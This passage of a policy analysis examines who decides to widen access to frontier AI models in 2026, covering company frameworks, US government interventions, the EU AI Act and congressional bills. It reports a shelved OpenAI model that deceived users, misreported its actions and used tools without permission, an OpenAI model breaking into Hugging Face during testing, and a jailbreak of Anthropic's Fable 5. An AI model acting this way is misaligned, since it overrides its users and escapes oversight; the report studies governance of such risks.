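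| Who can object or oversee | Staff, through reports of suspected breaches | Board committee | Internal safety council |
| Who hears afterwards | Board, trust and public | Public, with each frontier release | Governments, in some cases of serious risk |
| Later expansion | No rule on adding users | Covers significant changes, such as publishing weights | Review before general availability |
| Removing safeguards | Chemical and biological protections must stay as robust; other noteworthy changes need disclosure | Covered if earlier reports no longer apply | Company updates the safety case after release |

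### How good the written rules are

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs that process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Nearly all the frameworks lacked numerical limits on acceptable risk, capability thresholds for pausing development, and a systematic search for unknown risks.

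The study recorded Anthropic's older procedure for who makes the decision. Naming the deciders shows whom to hold responsible, but it does not make them impartial. The scores measure what companies had written down by 2025. A company may behave better or worse than its framework, and Anthropic has since rewritten its own.

The lack of limits on acceptable risk is a particular problem for expansions. If a company thinks a model's safeguards would stop 99% of serious attempts at misuse, it still needs a limit to tell whether that is good enough for a larger group of users. Without one, executives can always conclude that the remaining risk is acceptable.

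Developers' safety frameworks commonly provide for tests after release. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, lists features that many developers' policies share. These include internal and external oversight and a timetable for evaluations during training, before deployment and after deployment. Evaluations after deployment could provide good evidence for an expansion, but scheduling them does not oblige a company to keep access narrow until the results are in.

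### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what users asked for without checking with them, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*.

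*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was not always honest with users about which actions it had taken. It also continued tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. It did worse than its predecessor on both counts, although it was better at completing difficult tasks without help. These results may be connected, since a model that has learned to finish tasks alone has less need to stop and ask.

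Researchers at OpenAI raised the concerns during internal testing, and Jain explained the outcome in public, but neither fact shows who made the decision. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's leadership would make the final decision, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group. But the framework may not have applied in this case, because it deals with severe harms, and a model can lie about its work without being able to cause severe harm.

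People outside OpenAI also cannot tell where "the bar" was, because the company has not published a limit. OpenAI kept GPT-6.1 Astra inside the company, but it had released GPT-5.6 in July despite a similar, though infrequent, tendency to overstep what users intended. The fault may have occurred more often in the newer model, or been more dangerous because that model was more capable. OpenAI may also have become stricter after the summer's incidents.

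OpenAI has since described its approach as stricter. On the day it confirmed the cancellation, it also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The paper argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI was still working on a framework for these documents, which concern training rather than release.

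In its 18 November post *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI said that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. It described safeguards for three phases: sealed test environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misbehaviour once customers have the model. OpenAI had already released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by then, so the cancellation seems to have delayed it by weeks rather than many months.

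### Should the developer have the final say?

Much of the argument for developer authority is that developers know more about their models than outsiders do. They see how a model behaves in training and in daily use by their own staff long before outsiders can. OpenAI's researchers, for example, found the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra before any customer had the model. Testing methods also change quickly. In 2024 Anthropic decided against having its board approve tests in advance because its most accurate tests changed too often for that to be practical. An outside body would probably find it even harder to keep up.

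But developers also misjudge their own models. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do. In its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) records that some of its early evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In February 2026 it added that ruling out that a model had reached one of its thresholds for automated research required judgements that were "more subjective than we would like". As the evidence becomes less clear, a developer's inside knowledge becomes less useful and its other motives can influence the decision more.

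Developers can also act quickly. OpenAI's new monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity and requires roughly 20% more computing power. Only whoever runs the servers can act on such an alert immediately. This is a strong reason to let a developer restrict access without asking anyone, but a much weaker reason to let it expand access alone, because an expansion can usually wait a few days for a second opinion. A rule could let developers restrict access at once but require someone else's agreement to expand it.

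If a government or committee approves each expansion, the developer can point to the approval when something goes wrong. A developer that decides alone has nobody else to blame, which should make it more careful. But it will probably still not be careful enough, because it bears only part of the harm from a premature expansion.

The main objection to this arrangement is that the people who decide on a release also run the company. Anthropic acknowledges that work on its safety goals can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities", and it publishes the goals partly to hold itself to them. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer also propose changes to the policy that governs their decisions, though the board must approve any change. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026. Frequent revision is reasonable when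 the technology changes this fast, but it can also change the limits on the people who decide.

In the GPT-6.1 Astra case, OpenAI gave up a planned launch of a more capable model, and the news came a day before its annual developer conference, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026). This is some evidence against the view that developers care only about the next launch.

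The case is weaker evidence of what companies do when safety and profit conflict sharply. OpenAI also had a business reason to hold the model back, because customers do not want an agent that misreports its own work or uses tools without permission. A harder test would be a model that pleases its users but puts other people at risk. Zeff called the cancellation a rare case, and the public is less likely to hear about a model that a company released despite its researchers' doubts. OpenAI was also deciding on a first release, whereas a company that refuses an expansion may have to disappoint customers who already know what the model can do and are waiting for it.

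Anthropic suggests in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to judge whether each developer's safety arguments are adequate. Until third parties do this, a company could strengthen its internal procedure. Anthropic's policy, for example, names two decision-makers but has no rule for what happens if they disagree. Letting either of them block an expansion would take little time and give the Responsible Scaling Officer a veto. The officer would still be an employee, and so would need protection from dismissal for using it.

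## What happened when the US government took part in 2026?

Between April and July 2026, the US government objected to one expansion, forced two models off the market and persuaded OpenAI to hold back another. These were the most contested releases of the year, and the companies' own procedures did not settle them.

On 30 April the Trump administration told Anthropic that it opposed giving Mythos Preview to about 70 more organisations, according to AI Law Wiki's *White House Opposes Anthropic Mythos* (2026), which relies on reports by Bloomberg and the *Wall Street Journal*. On 2 June Anthropic gave access to about 150 more. Either the administration had dropped its objection by then, or Anthropic did not regard it as binding.

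### What Executive Order 14409 provides

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. He gave officials 60 days to set up two things (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026).

Under the order, a classified benchmark measures what AI models can do in cyber operations, and a model above a set threshold counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US signals intelligence, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. Only cyber capabilities count, so the order would not cover a model that was dangerous solely in biology.

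The other is a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". It can also work with the government to choose the partners who get early access.

Many news reports, including AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), wrongly describe the 30 days as a period before public release. The order provides for a review before the first limited stage, but none before the move from trusted partners to the public. A developer could complete the 30 days, give the model to 20 partners and open it to everyone a day later without departing from the order. The order also does not specify what should happen if the 30 days end without an answer.

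Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. The disclaimer limits only what officials can do under that section, and a later clause preserves the powers that departments already have under other laws. One of these was the Commerce Department's power over exports, which it used ten days later.

The voluntary design also has gaps unrelated to export law. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that major developers may decline to take part, that the criteria may cover too few models, and that the review may be too short to find the risks.

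### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and the less guarded Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. In the weeks before the launch, US officials, the UK's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

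Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower way past the safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says they prompted Fable to identify several software flaws, and in one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report. What happened next is disputed. The administration maintains that Anthropic failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

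At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required the company, "until further notice", to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for noncompliance, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

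Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends privately to tell a company that it needs an export licence. According to the legal analysis forum Just Security, the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to firms selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Using one to control access to an AI model was new. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by another law firm, Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second applies when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a foreign military intelligence service.

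Mayer Brown finds some factual basis for the second ground, given the models' reported capabilities, but no precedent for requiring a licence for every foreign person regardless of country or purpose. The department had also said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the directive set aside.

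Anthropic complied but objected the same evening. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally. It argued that the technique was narrow and that rival models could find the same flaws. Anthropic thought that recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would essentially stop all new frontier deployments. That seems right, since no developer has a jailbreak-proof model. Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but it wanted Congress to provide a transparent and fair process for doing so, grounded in technical facts.

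Anthropic was defending its own product, but at least one outside expert agreed with it. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, said almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the order.

Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked which criteria would lead the department to restore access, how long that would take and who in the administration would decide. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process they believed the law required. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none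 was necessary (S&P Global, 2026).

### What changed before the controls ended

Anthropic spent the next two weeks negotiating. Officials told the company they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with their security concerns, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). This goal did not include a measurable standard for Anthropic to meet.

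On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to come back online for more than 100 approved US companies and federal agencies. He wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place, but reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time". Fable 5 stayed offline, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first. That sequence makes sense if the main worry was that strangers would jailbreak the model, because the government knew the approved users and they had networks to defend, while anybody could sign up for Fable.

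Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited his department's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented". Anthropic restored Fable worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after switching it off.

The main technical change was a new classifier that Anthropic trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the government, examined the safeguards before and after the change. By Anthropic's account, they agreed that both sets were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, the new classifier is unlikely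 to fully explain why the department released the model on 30 June after blocking it on 12 June.

Anthropic also promised to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for future releases, and report malicious activity, according to 9to5Mac's account of Lutnick's letter. Anthropic itself offered to give the government early access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, to provide staff and computing power for government tests, and to warn promptly of significant jailbreaks. Prompt warnings might make Fable 5 safer, but early access helps only with later models, so the government used a dispute over one release to gain a larger role in later ones.

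The episode also led Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google to start drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity. Anthropic proposed four measures: how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's technique would presumably score low on the first measure, because every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration of the exploit. If officials and the company had agreed on such a scale before June, they could at least have based their discussion on the technique's score.

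The government still had influence over Mythos 5 after the controls ended. When Anthropic announced that the licence requirement had been lifted, it said it was still coordinating with the government on access for other Glasswing partners in the US and abroad. On 9 July, the model was still limited to a narrow set of American organisations, according to Quartz, a business news site.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

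The government asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's shutdown, and that the White House had previewed the model's abilities. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Lutnick on 24 June, and OpenAI began its limited preview two days later. Altman called this "bad news" in a public post, because the company had planned an open launch.

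Accounts differ on how much say the government had over the roughly 20 preview partners. OpenAI wrote that it had shared their participation with the government, while AsiaOne reported that only customers approved by the administration could use the model. If AsiaOne is right, the administration decided who got the model, rather than just receiving a list of partners it could object to.

CAISI tested the model while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" in which officials raised concerns and OpenAI resolved them. He named Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as participants. Quartz reported that the model's abilities in coding, biology and cybersecurity all drew scrutiny, so the review went beyond the cyber capabilities the executive order covers.

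On 7 July a source confirmed that the administration had approved a broad launch by OpenAI, and OpenAI announced the date that night. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), dated 8 July, reports both the source's account and a White House official's denial: "No such permission is required or granted." The official added that companies alone decide the timing and scope of their releases. GPT-5.6 became generally available on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

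Both accounts can be true in a narrow sense. The government had no formal permission to give, and OpenAI made the decision to launch. But OpenAI had wanted to launch in June and waited until officials were satisfied. In practice, the preview was a hold point with no published criteria for leaving it.

The government restricted the move from partner access to public release, a hold point that the executive order does not mention. The order also gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role, through its standards institute. But the Commerce Secretary signed the letters to Anthropic and took part in the talks with OpenAI, and his department's centre did the testing.

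### Control of the access lists

In July CNBC reported that Anthropic and OpenAI would need government approval for their Glasswing and Daybreak partner lists. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* presents this as already in effect. Quartz, relying on the same CNBC report, wrote that a new programme called Gold Eagle "would" give the government this authority. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve AI releases and that companies take part voluntarily.

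Gold Eagle is a clearinghouse for software flaws. The executive order called for such a body to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches, but gave it no role in deciding who may use a model. A separate clause lets developers and the government choose early partners together, but doesn't require them to. If officials used the clearinghouse to approve every partner, they would have a veto over those choices.

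By October, the scope of joint review with the government appeared narrower. Anthropic's published rules mention it only for Specialized Access, the tier for testing critical systems. Joint review makes the most sense there, because officials may know of threats to critical infrastructure that a private company does not.

### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had completed the voluntary framework by the deadline, but did not publish it. The executive order makes the benchmark classified, but not the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* quotes an official as saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and on 4 August officials reviewed the framework with a select group of companies at the White House. *‘Baffling’: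 White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that day that the administration had no plans to make the framework public.

Outsiders know about the review process mostly from people who took part or heard about it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account. The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing said that it didn't clearly define either term. Developers may submit a model for up to 30 days, in a form as close to launch-ready as possible. Officials from several parts of the administration review it, with no single agency in charge. During that time the model is kept in a high-security environment that logs access in detail, and the developer's own employees may have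 only limited use of it.

That last provision could be valuable because a company can use a powerful model internally for months before customers see it, and most oversight proposals start at release. But the provision would make the review more burdensome for the developer, which might then prefer to submit a model late or not at all.

The framework appears to exclude models with downloadable weights, which developers can't take back once released. These include models from Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba. A voluntary American process could probably do little about Chinese models anyway, but American developers publish weights too. Some of them see both a benefit and a drawback in the exclusion, because they avoid the review but may lose customers who prefer a model that the government has examined.

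Secrecy creates a similar advantage for large companies. A developer that attended the briefing can prepare its tests and timetable for the review, while others have to guess. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of groups from left and right wanted the framework published. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. There are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret, since a developer could train a model to score below a known threshold and an attacker could learn which abilities worry the government most. Those reasons apply much less to who reviews a model, how long they have and what a developer can do if it disagrees.

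### The review in October and November

Google's release of Gemini 4 Carbon is the clearest public example of the process in the autumn. Franzen (2026) reported in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* that Google announced the model on 28 October, gave it first to selected cyber defenders in its Fairwind Program, and promised wider access "as soon as possible" once it had gathered feedback and improved the guardrails. TrustList's product listing, *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026), adds that Google said it was taking part in the government's voluntary process for testing models before release. Google opened Carbon to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 10 November, according to Kavukcuoglu (2026) in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*.

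The limited stage lasted 13 days, as it had for GPT-5.6, but came about with far less public conflict. Google presented the stage as its own plan. It had some reason to start with defenders, since it had designed Carbon partly to find software flaws and check whether an attacker could exploit them. If the review followed the executive order, the government's 30 days would have come before 28 October, and Google alone would have decided to expand in November. But it isn't clear from Google's statement whether officials also helped decide when the stage ended.

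Because the framework is unpublished, outsiders depend on what companies and officials choose to disclose about each review. A developer can say it took part without revealing what the reviewers found, and readers may take the review as a sign of approval.

### Licensing or voluntary review?

Conner, writing for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the clearance of GPT-5.6 formalised a practice of government approval for frontier releases. In Conner's view, OpenAI agreed voluntarily in name only, because it had just watched the government shut down its rival's models. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who has co-written a bill on AI oversight, objected that political appointees were choosing who got new models, with "No law. No process. No oversight."

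The criticism also comes from the right. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, accused the administration of creating a "de facto licensing regime" that was more arbitrary than the previous administration's approach. David Sacks, Trump's former chief AI adviser, warned that restricting access to American models would undercut the president's own strategy for winning the AI race, as Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported.

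The administration responds that all testing and meetings are voluntary and that the executive order rules out a licensing requirement. It justifies its involvement on security grounds, chiefly the fear that hostile actors will bypass the safeguards on models that can find and exploit software flaws. Even Sacks acknowledged "some truth" in Anthropic's warnings about what Mythos could do. The case for some outside review is strong because so much of the harm from a mistake would fall on people outside the company. After the GPT-5.6 launch, Altman said that a company that wants broad access for a powerful model needs to be confident in its safety claims.

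Even if review was needed, it was not equally voluntary in all three cases. For Fable 5 and Mythos 5 it was not voluntary, because the letter of 12 June required a licence and threatened penalties. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a later post in which Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". His account is hard to reconcile with the White House's claim a week later that companies needed no permission.

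The case of GPT-5.6 is less clear. OpenAI gave its own reason for starting with a limited release: benchmarks cannot capture every way people might use or combine a model. But it had planned an open launch until the government asked for something else, and it said clearly that it did not want such a process to become the norm. The timing makes it likely that the Anthropic case influenced the decision, though this is an inference about motives. Carbon fits the administration's description best.

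A clearer test would be a case in which a developer declined a review, released its model and suffered no consequences. In the nearest case so far, Anthropic reportedly refused to withdraw Fable, and the government then imposed export controls. That dispute involved a specific complaint about a model already on sale, so it does not prove that the government would punish a company for skipping a review, though it does give other companies a reason not to skip one.

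If companies treat requests as orders, they have the burdens of licensing without the protections a licensing law would normally provide: a named decision-maker, set criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal. The informal process had the advantage of speed. OpenAI waited 13 days for general release, and a statutory agency might well have taken longer. But that speed depended on the goodwill of a few senior officials. A company that agrees to a request also has little to challenge in court, whereas Anthropic's customer could sue over the letter of 12 June.

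## What could the law let a regulator decide?

A legislature could replace informal requests and improvised letters with defined powers. The weakest is a right to be told about a release. A regulator might also test the model, attach conditions to its deployment, or order the developer to halt or recall it. The strongest is prior approval, under which a developer may not deploy a model until the regulator agrees. The Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic worked this way for foreign users. Most of the main AI laws and bills of 2025 and 2026 do not require prior approval.

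When a regulator can use a power matters as much as how strong that power is. If a developer's duties apply only at the first release, they do not cover a later expansion from 20 partners to the public.

### Disclosure and testing

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report covers, for example, the model's intended uses and any restrictions on its use. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires much the same. The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned the deployment of a model that created an unreasonable risk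 of critical harm, but later amendments removed the ban.

Neither law requires a regulator's approval, so a developer can publish an alarming report and release the model the same day. California can, however, fine a large developer that breaks its own framework up to $1 million. If a company's framework said that only vetted users would have access to a model until testers had attacked its safeguards, expanding access without that test would be illegal. But the state can enforce only what the company has promised, and Anthropic's policy, for example, contains no promise about adding users.

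Neither law mentions stages of deployment. The first report is due when outside customers get the model, even if there are only a few, and opening the same model to everyone does not require another report.

Senator Mark Warner's July bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, would give the NSA a right to test frontier models. A developer would have to give the agency a model, including its weights, at least 21 days before introducing it "into interstate or foreign commerce". The NSA would then offer security guidance, which the developer could ignore. The law firm King & Spalding, in *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access*, calls this a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime. A developer that withheld access would have a week to withdraw the model and hand it over before facing fines of at least $100,000 a day.

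Warner's bill does not make clear which stage of deployment it would apply to. The provision's heading refers to "public release", but its text refers to commerce, which could include a sale to a few partners. If the bill covers only public release, the NSA would test the model just before general availability, when evidence from a limited stage might already exist. If it also covers sales to partners, the 21 days would come before the first partner got access, as the 30 days in Executive Order 14409 do.

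A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal goes further by requiring developers above a set level of computing power to submit their models to the Energy Department for testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Compulsory testing is close to prior approval, but prior approval also requires an official with the power to refuse a model's release.

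### The European Union's powers

The EU AI Act gives regulators the strongest powers of any existing law written for AI models. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

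The Commission can demand documents from a developer. If these are not enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model and its source code. It can then tell the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer has a right to be heard, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine.

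Under Article 93 of the Act, the Commission can require measures to reduce a risk only if its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Oddly, the article doesn't set this condition for a restriction or recall, which would usually cost a developer more. It requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate", a test that applies to all these measures. General principles of EU law, such as proportionality, would presumably stop the Commission from recalling a model on a weak suspicion.

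A developer does not need the Commission's permission to move a model between stages. The Commission could still use its power to restrict availability, for example by ordering a developer to keep a model limited to vetted users or to restrict it to them again after a wider release. But to prevent an expansion, the Commission would have to learn of the plan and act first, and nothing in the Act makes the developer wait.

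The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily sign to show they comply with the Act, deals with expansion more directly. A developer that signs it may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only after determining that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must reduce them first, and may have to restrict or withdraw the model. The Code's examples of safeguards include limiting access to vetted users and widening it gradually based on monitoring. It also suggests that developers run lighter evaluations at chosen trigger points, which can include a change in who has access.

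A signatory would break its commitment if it opened a restricted model to the public while believing the risks were unacceptable. But the developer sets the criteria for "acceptable" and judges whether the model meets them. It sends the Commission a report on its reasoning but does not need an answer before going ahead.

### The bills in the House

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Cybersecurity Dive, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish risk frameworks and reports, and CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, would certify independent organisations to audit them. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than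 good as written because it overrides state AI laws so broadly.

*The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026) counts risk mitigation as acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard could allow an expansion that adds more risk than benefit. Suppose a model brings benefits worth 100 and risks worth 10 when only vetted defenders can use it, and opening it to the public would add 20 in benefits and 50 in risks. The model would still pass, with total benefits of 120 and total risks of 60. To prevent this, a regulator would need to apply the test separately to the benefits and risks that each expansion adds.

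In July, Obernolte and Trahan turned one part of the draft into a bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as reported in Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The bill keeps the same standard and has licensed auditors apply it to the largest developers at least every six months. It requires a public report for a new model or a "substantial modification", defined as a significant change in how a model is deployed that calls for a new risk assessment. The bill's examples are releasing the weights, allowing a new kind of fine-tuning and adding a feature. They don't include admitting more users, but a Commerce Department official would write the detailed criteria and could probably include expanding access from partners to the public.

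Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could also suspend or restrict a model after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk that the model will contribute to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as an autonomous cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. An order could apply to particular users, purposes or means of access, or depend on whether certain safeguards are in place, so the Secretary could scale back a deployment without shutting the model down. Breaking an order could cost a developer up to $10 million a day.

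This power suits emergencies better than ordinary expansions. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, criticizes it for letting the government see a lot but act only on large events. For example, developers would have to report a loss of control even if it harmed nobody, but the Secretary could not issue an order without finding that a catastrophe was imminent. When a deployment expands, usually nobody knows how well the safeguards will work with many more users. That uncertainty would be hard to call an imminent catastrophe, so the developer could go ahead.

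The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would give a similar power to the Secretary of Homeland Security. The Secretary would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred, such as a model sabotaging an instruction to shut it down, or unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in damage. The Secretary could then order a proportionate response, from suspending some accounts to shutting the system down. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office, describes the power more broadly, as one over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm".

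The Kill Switch Act defines an incident broadly enough to include any case in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, that could cover a coding agent that deletes a file nobody asked it to delete, so the proportionality requirement would have to prevent overreaction. But the definition excludes anything that happens during structured testing, so it is debatable whether it would have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, which an OpenAI model carried out during a test.

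The table compares who could stop a deployment under the laws and bills with detailed texts, and on what grounds.

| Law or bill | Who could stop a deployment | Standard | Remedy | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Necessary and appropriate | Restriction, withdrawal or recall, backed by fines | Right to be heard, then EU courts |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Nobody but the developer | None for release | Fines for breaking the disclosure rules | Ordinary courts |
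| Secure AI Development Act | Nobody, if the NSA has had access | None for release | Daily fines for withholding access | A week to comply before enforcement |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Suspension or restriction | Hearing in the department, then a federal court |
| Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Secretary | A covered incident has occurred | Proportionate action, up to shutdown | Petition to the Secretary, and a federal appeals court |

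### The stalled talks in the Senate

Senators discussed a stronger power in September. Negotiators were considering a duty on companies to design safe products, with some role for the federal courts (Rozen, 2026, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). The draft would also override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By 29 September the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November elections (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

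That month, two senators tried to pass AI bills by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if any senator objects. John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act failed, according to Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). On 29 September, Warner tried to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, but Ted Cruz objected, as Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*. So neither defeat shows how a majority would have voted.

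### Would a regulator decide better?

A premature release can harm people who have no say in a company's decisions but have some say in who governs them. Their representatives can question officials, as four House members did after the Fable shutdown. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to the Senate with organisations such as Consumer Reports and Common Cause. They argued that the government, not AI companies, should set binding safety standards, and that independent evaluation should be mandatory.

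A regulator can also hold rival companies to the same rule. Without one, a company that keeps a model with vetted users for an extra month may lose customers to a less careful competitor. A shared rule reduces that risk. This may be one reason OpenAI has asked for regulation. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* quotes a September post in which Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief of global affairs, said the company was lobbying Congress for mandatory national safety requirements. Lehane also wanted global standards, even if they slowed the progress of AI.

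A large company may also welcome rules because smaller rivals can't afford to follow them. The FRONTIER Act reduces this problem by limiting its audits under government-licensed verifiers to developers that have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years.

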